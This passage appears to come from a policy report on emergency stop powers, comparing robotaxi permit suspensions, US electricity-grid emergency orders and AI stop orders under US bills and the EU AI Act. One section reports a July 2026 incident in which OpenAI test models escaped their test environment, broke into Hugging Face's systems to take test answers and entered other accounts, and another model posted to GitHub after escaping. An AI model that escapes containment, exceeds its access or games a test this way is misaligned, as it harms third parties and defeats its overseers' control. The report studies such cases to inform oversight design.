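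Nobody found out how that would have worked, because Cruise never regained its driverless permits and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024. Cruise had already settled with the pedestrian for $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024), which also reports that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

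The CPUC's fine was small by comparison. It was approved on 20 June 2024 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). Cruise was fined $7,500, the daily maximum, for each of the 15 days it withheld information, or $112,500 in total (Claims Journal, 2024). Federal penalties later that year came to $2 million. A company the size of General Motors could easily absorb these sums, so the threat of losing its permits was a much stronger reason to be honest.

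The suspension was probably not a mistake. Cruise's recall confirmed that its software had a dangerous fault. If that had been the only problem, a short pause until the company updated the software might have been enough. But the DMV doubted that Cruise was telling it everything, so it could not safely rely on a narrow remedy, and its rules offered no formal restriction short of suspension.

### The rules of April 2026

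The DMV now has those intermediate options. On 28 April 2026 it adopted revised rules that let it limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or keep its cars off the road in certain weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also restrict hours of operation or require a human in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that shows how it fixed the problem.

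The new rules also close the reporting gap from the Cruise case by requiring companies to report collisions under every type of permit. Companies must also report cars that become stuck in traffic. The DMV previously learned of such incidents from social media and the news. It can formally demand information from a company and take action if the company does not respond.

Police cannot write a traffic ticket to a car with no driver. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, has let them issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

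The notices are a weak check. According to the State Assembly's briefing, the rules specify no penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with the notices. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report itself. That is a strange choice after the Cruise case. Requiring officers to send each notice directly to the DMV would take very little effort.

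Cities gained a more useful power called emergency geofencing, which lets local emergency officials mark a temporary zone on the map. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. No other robotaxis may enter until the emergency ends. The DMV may restrict or suspend a company that ignores the order. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency-response rules. San Francisco still cannot decide whether robotaxis operate there, but its emergency officials no longer need a state agency's help to keep them away from a fire.

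### Waymo in the December 2025 power cut

The emergency rules were not yet in force when a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went out across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

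Waymo paused the service without a regulator's order and needed no one's permission to resume it the next day. The company later updated its software to handle blacked-out traffic lights better.

A voluntary pause can be the fastest kind of stop, because the company already knows where its cars are and needs no legal finding. But the mayor got one by calling the chief executive, an option a fire captain doesn't have. Companies must now staff an emergency line that answers within 30 seconds. Such a line would have helped more than geofencing, because a car stuck at a dead traffic light cannot leave a zone in two minutes.

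In this case the cars were dangerous because they had stopped. A stopped car may be safer for its passengers but block an ambulance, so a stop order for a moving system has to specify where the system should end up.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

The DMV used its new intermediate powers against Waymo the following autumn. The problems had begun in May, when a passenger posted that a Waymo car had sped through a closed freeway construction zone with police behind it. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its freeway service that month. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that it recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June.

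The problem recurred after Waymo returned to the freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The restriction covers both deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

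The DMV took six days this time, compared with 22 for Cruise. The power to impose a narrower restriction probably helped, because officials could act without ending a service that was providing over a million trips a month by September 2025. But the evidence was also easier to gather. The incidents happened in front of road crews and police, a video of one was on social media, and Waymo had already recalled cars over freeway safety, so nobody had to persuade the company to admit that something had happened.

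Counting from May, the problem lasted almost six months, although Waymo kept its cars off the freeways for part of that time. The drawback of a voluntary pause, as Waymo's return to the freeways illustrates, is that the company can usually restart when it chooses, even though its repair may not work. The November restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

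The public heard about the restriction only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. By then Waymo had stopped using freeways everywhere, not just in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo emphasised that the construction-zone incident had caused no injuries or collisions.

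### From robotaxis to a model used everywhere

A robotaxi company runs much the same software in every city, so a fault found in one city may exist in the others. Cruise and Waymo each voluntarily extended a Californian order to the rest of the country. A hosted AI model is even less tied to a place, and its developer may also decide that a partial halt is impractical or looks irresponsible. One agency's order can therefore stop a model everywhere, and if the order is mistaken, the harm can be just as widespread.

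Limits by task, such as a block on cybersecurity work, would make more sense for a model than limits by place. But something like emergency geofencing could also work for AI agents. A hospital or power company could have the right to tell a developer to keep its agents off that organisation's systems within minutes, without proving that the model is unsafe for everyone else.

Agents could also cause trouble by stopping abruptly, as Waymo's cars did. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's data might leave the records unusable. Developers should have to plan how an agent will finish or undo its current task, and regulators should check the plan before an emergency.

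Evidence would be harder to get than it was in California, where robotaxis operate on public streets in front of pedestrians, police and people with phones. Most uses of a model are private, and often only the developer has the full record. If the developer gave CAISI one summary and Homeland Security a different one, both agencies might fail to notice what was missing. The better rule would require the first agency that hears of a serious incident to demand the original logs within a day and share them immediately with every other agency that can order a stop.

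## Can emergency power be fast without being misused? The electricity grid

California's DMV took six days to bar Waymo's cars from freeways, but a power grid can collapse in minutes, so its operators may cut off whole neighbourhoods without asking a regulator first. The US Energy Secretary also has emergency powers over the grid, and since May 2025 has used them to keep ageing power plants open past their planned closing dates. Letting operators act without prior approval makes a stop fast, but the Secretary's use of emergency powers shows how a temporary order can last for years.

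### Who controls the grid

State regulators approve most new power plants and transmission lines, and many also review each utility's long-term plans for building and closing plants. At the federal level, the NRC licenses nuclear reactors, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses many hydroelectric dams and oversees interstate electricity markets.

Grid operators run the system from minute to minute, deciding which plants run, and check whether their region will have enough power in future. Some are large utilities, and others are independent organisations such as the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the Midwest. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, explains in a court brief that MISO's forecasts build on plans its member states have reviewed.

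The Energy Secretary can override these arrangements under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, even if nobody requests it. The Secretary must first find that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The Secretary can then order almost any temporary change to how the system runs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026).

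Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, covers cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing, and the Secretary can then issue orders without notice or a hearing. The Secretary must consult grid operators and other governments only as far as the urgency allows. The consultation requirement in the AI Kill Switch Act has no such exception. No President appears to have used section 215A.

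| Emergency power | Who decides | How quickly | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off customers | The grid operator's control room | Within minutes | When the operator has enough supply again |
| 202(c) order that a grid operator requests | The Energy Secretary | Often within a day | Usually after a few days |
| 202(c) order to keep a plant open | The Energy Secretary | Days before the planned closure | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |
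| 215A order | The Energy Secretary, once the President has identified an emergency | No notice or hearing needed | After 15 days, unless the President makes a new written determination |

### Authority to cut off customers

The current in American power lines alternates at 60 hertz (cycles per second) when supply matches demand. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls. Generators then disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can bring down the whole grid. An operator who can't find more supply has to reduce demand by cutting customers off, which is called load shedding.

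Reliability standards settle in advance who may order emergency power cuts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes the standards and FERC approves them. Control-room staff must be certified and must act when the system is in danger. Each grid operator must have a plan for cutting load quickly enough to deal with an emergency, and utilities must obey the operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. If the grid's frequency falls too fast for people to respond, automatic relays disconnect customers.

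These standards were still voluntary when a blackout hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at about 2:14 pm without its operators noticing. Three of the company's high-voltage lines then touched trees and shut down between 3:05 and 3:42. The joint US–Canadian task force concluded in its 2004 report that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout if operators had done it before another major line failed at about 4:06 pm.

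Operators did not make the cut, and over the next seven minutes or so the failure spread across eight states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost 61,800 megawatts of supply, roughly forty times what operators could have cut deliberately.

FirstEnergy's operators didn't need anyone's permission to act, but they didn't know how much trouble they were in. MISO was supposed to be watching the wider region, but its main analysis tool was not working properly for most of the afternoon. Having a second organisation monitor the grid added little, because both failed to see the problem at the same time.

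The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut load under approved guidelines. People in Cleveland will blame an operator who cuts their power to prevent a larger blackout, and the operator can never prove that the larger blackout would have happened. An official who stops an AI model before it does any damage would have the same problem. In 2005 Congress made reliability standards compulsory, and the first ones took effect two years later.

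### Texas in February 2021

A severe winter storm tested those arrangements in Texas. The cold shut down power plants and cut gas supplies while demand for heating rose. ERCOT's control room made the important decisions in under two hours, according to the timeline from ERCOT and the joint FERC–NERC inquiry.

| Time on 15 February | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 am | ERCOT declared the first of three emergency levels |
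| 1:20 am | It declared the highest level and ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts |
| 1:51 am | Frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, and ERCOT ordered much larger cuts |
| 1:55 am | Frequency rose above 59.4 hertz again |
| About 2 am | Orders to cut load reached 10,500 megawatts |
| Later that day | Cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, many more generators could have disconnected, and the whole Texas grid might have collapsed. Restarting it could have taken weeks. There was too little time for any regulator to hold even a short meeting.

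The cuts were almost certainly necessary, but they did terrible harm. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for days, and the federal inquiry put the death toll at 210 or more. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages so that no household would lose power for long, but they had to cut so much that many couldn't. They also cut power to some wells and processing plants that supplied gas to power stations, because the owners had never registered these sites as critical. This made the shortage worse.

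ERCOT stopped ordering outages late on 17 February, once enough plants were running again. But it kept wholesale electricity at its maximum price, $9,000 per megawatt-hour, for about another 32 hours, which was longer than necessary. This related emergency measure was meant to attract supply during a shortage, and the people deciding whether to end it had no frequency reading from which they could tell that the shortage was over.

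### What an AI control room would need

An AI developer or a government agency could copy much of this. It could authorise trained staff on duty around the clock to slow or suspend a model without consulting a chief executive or a Cabinet secretary. Staff would have a written plan for when to act and which partial measures to try first, and the law could protect them if they followed it. ERCOT's operators started by cutting 1,000 megawatts and cut more as the frequency fell. Staff at an AI developer could similarly block one account, then one capability, then the whole model.

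The comparison is limited because no single number measures the danger from an AI model. Everyone on the grid can measure its frequency, and engineers know roughly what happens at 59.4 hertz. A sudden rise in blocked hacking requests, however, might come from a criminal attack or a university exercise. Staff could act automatically on a few clear signals, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, but would have to use judgement for most others.

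Grid operators also have less reason to hesitate than AI developers. An independent operator such as ERCOT doesn't own the power plants or sell electricity to households, whereas a developer that suspends its own model loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. It therefore makes sense for an AI law to require developers to give their staff this authority, and to let an outside agency use it too. The agency would need live information about how people were using the model. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had all the authority they needed but couldn't use it effectively because their alarm wasn't working.

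Finally, operators can restore power as soon as supply recovers, without anyone having to decide whether electricity is safe. An AI model that has just helped with an attack could still help with another after a restart. Control-room staff should therefore be able to order a short stop, but someone else should decide whether to restart the model.

### The Campbell plant

Most of the Energy Secretary's emergency orders used to be short. One in September 2023 allowed Texas power plants to exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days during a heat wave. The Department of Energy still issues short orders and can do so quickly. On 1 September 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, applied for an order and received it the same day, according to the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

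In May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright began using the same power for a different purpose, to keep a plant from closing as planned. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, had announced in 2021 that it would close its J.H. Campbell coal plant 15 years early, on 31 May 2025. Both the Michigan Public Service Commission and MISO had approved the plan. On 23 May, Wright ordered MISO and the utility to keep the plant available. MISO does not appear to have asked for the order, and the Congressional Research Service notes that MISO had not identified any specific reliability risk when it approved the closure.

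Wright has renewed the order six times, most recently on 13 November 2026. That order lasts until 12 February 2027, more than twenty months after the plant was due to close. He has also renewed orders for six other plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. By the end of November 2026, the department had issued 33 orders to keep these seven plants open.

These orders compel a company to keep operating, which is the opposite of stopping it. The Congressional Research Service found no case on the department's website in which it had used section 202(c) to make a generator reduce its output or shut down. The orders are still useful evidence about emergency powers in general, because they also involve an official declaring an emergency and overriding other agencies' decisions, after which someone has to decide when the emergency is over.

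Estimates of the cost of running Campbell differ widely. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) cites company filings that put it at over $248 million by June 2026, or $642,000 a day. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner had spent more than $300 million by November. But according to Canary Media, a lawyer for Consumers Energy told the court that the net cost so far was only $43 million. The public figures do not explain the gap. Whichever estimate is right, electricity customers are likely to pay most of the cost.

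### Whether there was an emergency

The department's case begins with a NERC forecast that MISO's region faced an "elevated risk" of shortages in the summer of 2025. Wright also notes that Campbell ran at over 650 megawatts every day during Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, according to T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order*. He claims in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) that keeping such plants available has "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives".

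The department also expects demand to grow quickly, partly because of AI. In July 2025 it projected that US demand would rise by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with data centres accounting for about half. If plants closed as planned, the average number of hours a year with too little power would rise from 8.1 to 817. If none closed, it would still rise to about 270. The department cautioned that grid operators would not let this happen in practice, and that the numbers are a guide to where the country needs more supply.

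Dan Scripps, who chairs the Michigan Public Service Commission, told Axios in *Michigan order signals next stage of Energy Department's coal support* (2025) that there was "no existing energy emergency in either Michigan or MISO". The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) argues that NERC writes its forecasts to help states and grid operators plan, and that the forecasts can't show whether the region needs any particular plant. Environmental groups say nobody has produced evidence that the Campbell plant ever prevented an outage.

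The state has the better argument about the first order. A forecast that shortages are possible in bad conditions is a reason to plan, and the state and MISO had already planned for the closure. The winter evidence supports the department more, since a plant that runs every day in a storm is clearly useful. But if Campbell had closed, other plants might have supplied the same power, perhaps at a higher price. To show that keeping Campbell open prevented a blackout, the department would have to show that the region had no spare capacity at the time.

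The long-term forecast is a serious concern but a poor basis for a 90-day emergency order. When the department wrote its rules for section 202(c) in 1981, it said a utility could get help with an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself".

### A ruling on an expired order

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled more than a year after the order ended.

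| Date | What happened | Campbell order in force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | Wright issued the first order | First |
| 24 July 2025 | The challengers went to court | First |
| 8 September 2025 | The department answered objections to the first order | Second |
| 15 May 2026 | The court heard arguments | Fourth |
| 11 September 2026 | The court cancelled the first order | Sixth |
| 26 October 2026 | The department asked for a rehearing | Sixth |
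| 13 November 2026 | Wright issued the seventh order | Sixth, expiring the next day |

At the hearing, the administration argued that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency exists, Inside Climate News reported. All three judges disagreed. The Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy* summarises the ruling as saying that section 202(c) applies when a risk of substantial harm needs immediate action from the department rather than the states. The "mere possibility" of a shortfall was not enough without details of how severe or likely it was, or when and where it might happen. The court warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

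Wright issued his seventh order two months later. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, calls this defiance, and Wright did ignore the court's reasoning. It is less clear that he violated the ruling, because the court had cancelled only the first order, and such rulings normally do not take effect while a request for rehearing is pending. West Virginia and twelve other states supported that request, so the states disagree about how much emergency power the department should have.

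The department has now lost that attempt as well, Howland (2026) reported on 8 December in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*. It could still go to the Supreme Court. Earthjustice represents groups contesting orders for six plants in five states, including Campbell, and the Michigan ruling should help them. But more than eighteen months after the first order, none of these challenges had closed a plant.

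### Why the 90-day limit did not end the orders

Congress added the 90-day limit in 2015, which applies only to orders that may conflict with environmental rules. The Secretary can renew such an order for another 90 days whenever the department considers it necessary, and the law does not cap the number of renewals.

The official who declared the emergency therefore also decides whether it has ended. To end the order, Wright would have had to admit that the plant was no longer needed, or perhaps that it never had been. Critics say agencies that approve drugs have the same reluctance to admit error, but here it makes officials slow to end an emergency order rather than to issue one.

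Courts were also too slow to help. The appeals court ruled 476 days after the first order, more than five times as long as that order lasted. Each renewal was a new order with its own evidence, so opponents had to object again. Michigan's attorney general needed more than 90 pages to object to the fifth one (Nessel, 2026).

Consumers Energy, the company under the order, had little reason to fight it and took part in the case mainly to protect its right to recover the extra costs from customers. An AI developer whose model was offline would lose money every day and couldn't pass the loss on, so it would probably sue much sooner, though it might prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

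The expiry date did force Wright to publish a new order every three months, with reasons that opponents could attack. Orders that grid operators request usually lapse within days, because the operators stop asking once the heat wave or storm has passed. The limit works when someone other than the Secretary has to say that the emergency is continuing.

Two bills in Congress would apply this insight in different ways. S. 4337 would let the department delay a plant's closure only if the grid operator requested it and nothing else could meet the emergency. The department would also have to consider the cost to customers before renewing an order. H.R. 7977 would apply the 90-day limit to every emergency order, require the emergency to exist already or be expected within six months, and make the department disclose the cost of compliance. S. 4337 would do more to prevent endless renewals. H.R.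 7977 would still let the Secretary renew an order repeatedly, though its narrower definition of an emergency would make this harder to justify.

Section 215A is a partial alternative because the President has to make a new written determination every 15 days. That takes the decision away from the Secretary, but a President who wanted the first order will probably want the second. Renewal can be a weak check. National emergencies lapse unless the President renews them each year, yet some have continued for decades. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) calls them nearly impossible to end without the President's cooperation, because Congress in practice needs enough votes to override a veto.

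The FRONTIER Act would share some of this weakness. The Commerce Secretary could renew its 90-day stop orders by making a new finding, as Wright did each time he renewed the Campbell order. The bill gives developers better protection than section 202(c) gives Michigan, because every order must state what would end it. But the Secretary would still judge whether the developer had met those criteria, and anyone worried about political misuse of a stop power should want someone else to review that judgment.

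Congress could require CAISI or a licensed evaluator to assess the danger before any renewal of an emergency order. If the assessor found that the danger had passed, the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. Congress could also require a court to rule before the first renewal took effect. The Secretary could then act quickly at the start, when speed matters most, but would need more support to keep a model offline for months.

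### Cutting off data centres

The grid also gives officials a physical way to stop AI systems, because the data centres that run them need huge amounts of electricity. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires large users that connect to the ERCOT grid after 2025 to have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when ERCOT orders load shedding. The rule applies to users that need 75 megawatts or more, which includes many large data centres. It exempts critical gas facilities, some of which were mistakenly cut off in 2021.

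ERCOT can also act before it reaches that point. If a shortage is near and it has used most of its other options, it can have large users switch to backup generators or reduce their demand, which makes households more likely to keep their power.

The Energy Department has used section 202(c) for a similar purpose. In January 2026, before Winter Storm Fern peaked, it authorised ERCOT to direct data centres and other large sites to run their backup generators as a last resort. PJM and the utility Duke Energy received similar authority two days later. It is unclear how often grid operators have used these generators.

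None of this gives Texas or the federal government a general power to stop a dangerous AI model. ERCOT can cut off a data centre when the grid is short of electricity, but not because of what the centre's computers are doing. British proposals to shut down data centres in an AI emergency have a different purpose. Colgan and colleagues found no lawful way for US officials to quickly cut power to an AI system that had escaped control, and Senate Bill 6 does not appear to create one.

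The equipment would also be a clumsy way to stop a model. Backup generators might keep the computers running for hours or days after the grid supply was cut. A developer may run the same model in several data centres, some of them outside Texas. One data centre may also serve thousands of unrelated customers, perhaps including hospitals and banks, and all of them would lose service if it shut down.

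Still, the Texas law solves a practical problem that AI legislation often leaves until later. A new data centre has to install the switch before it connects to the grid, and the utility knows in advance who will use it. A similar requirement for AI emergencies would be fairly cheap to add while companies are still building data centres. Legislators would then have to decide who could order the switch to be used, on what evidence, and whether the backup generators had to shut down too.

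## What a stop order can reach, and who can issue one outside Washington

An order to an AI developer stops only the copies of a model that the developer can switch off. The same model may also be running in a cloud company's data centre, on the developer's internal research network, or on a stranger's computer. Officials who want to stop it need legal power over whoever is running it, who may not be the developer.

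### Where the model is running

The times below are rough estimates, apart from the first, which is based on the June shutdown.

| Where the model runs | Who has to act | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its developer's own service | The developer | Hours | The developer's internal copies, and actions that agents have already started |
| Through cloud resellers | The developer and each reseller | Hours, if the order covers all of them | Any copy outside the order |
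| Only inside the developer | The developer | Minutes once staff notice a problem, which can take much longer | Anything the model has left on outside systems |
| On the computers of people who downloaded the weights | Everyone with a copy | No reliable limit | Most existing copies |
| In a service that a hospital or utility depends on | The developer and the organisation | As fast as the organisation can switch to something else | The fallback, if there is one |

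Anthropic was able to take two models offline worldwide in under five hours in June because it controlled access to both. A shutdown is more complicated when a model is resold. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' frontier models through their cloud platforms, and a customer may have a contract only with the cloud company. If an order names only the developer, the reseller may not know whether it has to obey, and the customer may not know whom to ask. Officials can avoid this by addressing the order to everyone who provides access to the model.

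An order to take a model off the market has no effect if only the developer's staff use it. Officials would have to order the developer to stop running it, or to remove its tools and network access.

A stop order is hardest to enforce once people have downloaded a model's weights. Officials can ask websites to remove the file and cloud companies to refuse to run it, which would stop many casual users. But officials can't disable a copy on a private server if its owner ignores them.

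A stop order may take effect too quickly for a hospital or a utility. A developer can cut off a hospital in minutes, but the staff may need days to move to another system. An order could give such users notice, or exempt them by name, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5 when he first eased the June restrictions. Secretary Califano gave phenformin patients time to change treatment. An exemption makes less sense if the model puts the hospital at risk, for example because attackers can use it to get into the hospital's records.

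### Limiting, slowing or replacing a model

Partial measures can restrict a model while protecting the users who depend on it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider several such measures, but which one works depends on how the model causes harm.

Removing a feature helps when the danger comes from what the model can do by itself. An agent without internet access or the ability to run code can't break into a computer network, though it can still answer questions. If the answers are the danger, as with instructions for making a pathogen, the developer has to block the subject instead. Blocking a subject relies on classifiers, and a broken classifier may have caused the emergency.

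Slowing the service helps prevent harms that need many requests. Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 requests to search a set of networks for weaknesses. Cutting an account's limit from 1,000 requests an hour to 10 would lengthen the job from about four days to more than a year. But the attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, and a limit does nothing about a single dangerous answer.

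Going back to an older model makes sense when the danger comes from an ability the older one lacks. Anthropic already does this on a small scale by sending Opus 4.8 the requests that Fable 5's new classifier blocks. But an older model may have the same weakness, as Anthropic found when it tested other models in June.

Switching to an older model can also create problems. A hospital's software may depend on how one model formats its answers, and another model might leave out a field or phrase a warning differently. The developer also needs enough spare computing power to serve everyone who switches at once. Organisations that depend on a model should therefore test the fallback before an emergency, and developers should tell them how long it will remain available.

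Officials may still prefer a total shutdown because anyone can check it by sending the model a request and seeing whether it responds. Checking that a filter blocks every dangerous request takes expert testers and time, so a regulator that wants to use narrow measures in an emergency has to build its testing capacity beforehand.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a model caused an emergency during its developer's own test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of its newest public model, alongside a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) says its staff had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left off the classifiers that protect the public service to see the models' full abilities.

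The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models exploited an unknown flaw in software that connected it to the outside. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems and took the answers from its production database. The models also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

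Hugging Face found the intruder and began containing it without knowing whose it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI agent system from start to finish. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity, and five days after the disclosure OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the danger without needing a government order. Hugging Face blocked the activity on its own systems, using a Chinese model that it ran itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described another case the day before,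 in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

Suspending OpenAI's public service would not have removed the danger. Customers would have lost a version of GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on, while the test continued with a version that had most of them off. The prototype had no customers, so the suspension would not have affected it. An order could have helped only if it covered the systems OpenAI ran internally and officials had known about the intrusion in time. The public first heard about the intrusion from the victim.

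The legal consequences have been limited so far. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, although its chief executive saw no malicious intent. The more important response came from the European Commission, which was about to gain powers over the most advanced models.

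### What the EU AI Act lets the Commission do

General-purpose AI models do not need approval before release in the European Union. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting a board of the member states, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation the Commission adopted in July, makes this a strong power on paper. Evaluators can demand access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing.

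Under the next article, *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission "may request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's text of *Article 101*.

The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission asks for the model to be withdrawn altogether, only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". General EU law would still require the Commission to act proportionately, but a developer can't tell from Article 93 what would lead to a withdrawal, or what it would have to do to get the model back on the market.

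Under the article, a developer can avoid a stop by proposing commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding. This resembles the deal that ended the June shutdown in the United States, except that the EU's procedural regulation lists reasons for reopening a closed case, including broken commitments, misleading information and a significant change in the risk.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves these formal measures for cases where dialogue is not enough. Fining a developer also takes time, since the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It could keep its model running in the meantime.

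The July regulation adds a faster route for emergencies. The Commission can order interim measures if a developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. These include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI rules, strongly supported this provision in draft.

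The July regulation expressly provides for restricting models from the European market. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, who told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the Commission's AI Office cannot do so. He also said that the office's powers go no further than fines.

Scannell's doubt is more reasonable as a prediction about enforcement. Article 93 does not mention interim measures, and under the Act the Commission was to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could therefore argue in court that a procedural regulation cannot create a new power to stop a model. Article 101 also doesn't expressly list disobeying an interim measure as grounds for a fine, and the provision on interim measures sets no time limit and no test for lifting them. If the Commission used this provision, a court would probably have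 to settle several of these points while the model was offline.

### How the 2026 amendment moved powers to the AI Office

EU law distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system built on it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most systems. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 83*, a national authority can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if its maker doesn't correct certain formal faults, such as missing documents.

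Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from an independent organisation, called a notified body, before they go on sale. The requirement covers certain biometric systems and AI in some products that already need outside certification. A notified body can suspend its certificate if the system stops meeting the rules, but ordering it off the market is the authorities' job.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For coherence, lawmakers wanted the body that supervises a model to supervise the developer's own products too.

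| Product | Who checks it before release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Nobody has to | The Commission |
| The model developer's own chatbot | Nobody, unless it counts as high-risk | The AI Office |
| A hiring tool that another company builds on the model | That company | The national authority |
| A safety component in an electricity or water system | Its maker, in most cases | The national authority |

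The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for certifying any system it supervises that needs an outside check, which gives one institution the power both to approve these systems and to act against them. The Office has to give the certification work to notified bodies, but they act on the Commission's behalf. If such a system later proved dangerous, the Office would have to act against a product certified in its name. Few systems are likely to fall into this group, since most chatbots need no certificate.

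Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, a national authority that suspected a problem with one of these systems could not step in. It would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office could take up to four months to say whether it would act. EU medicines law, by contrast, allowed France to suspend Diane 35 on its own territory while the rest of Europe considered the evidence. Lawmakers could have kept a similar emergency power for chatbots, with a short time limit, without giving up the single supervisor.

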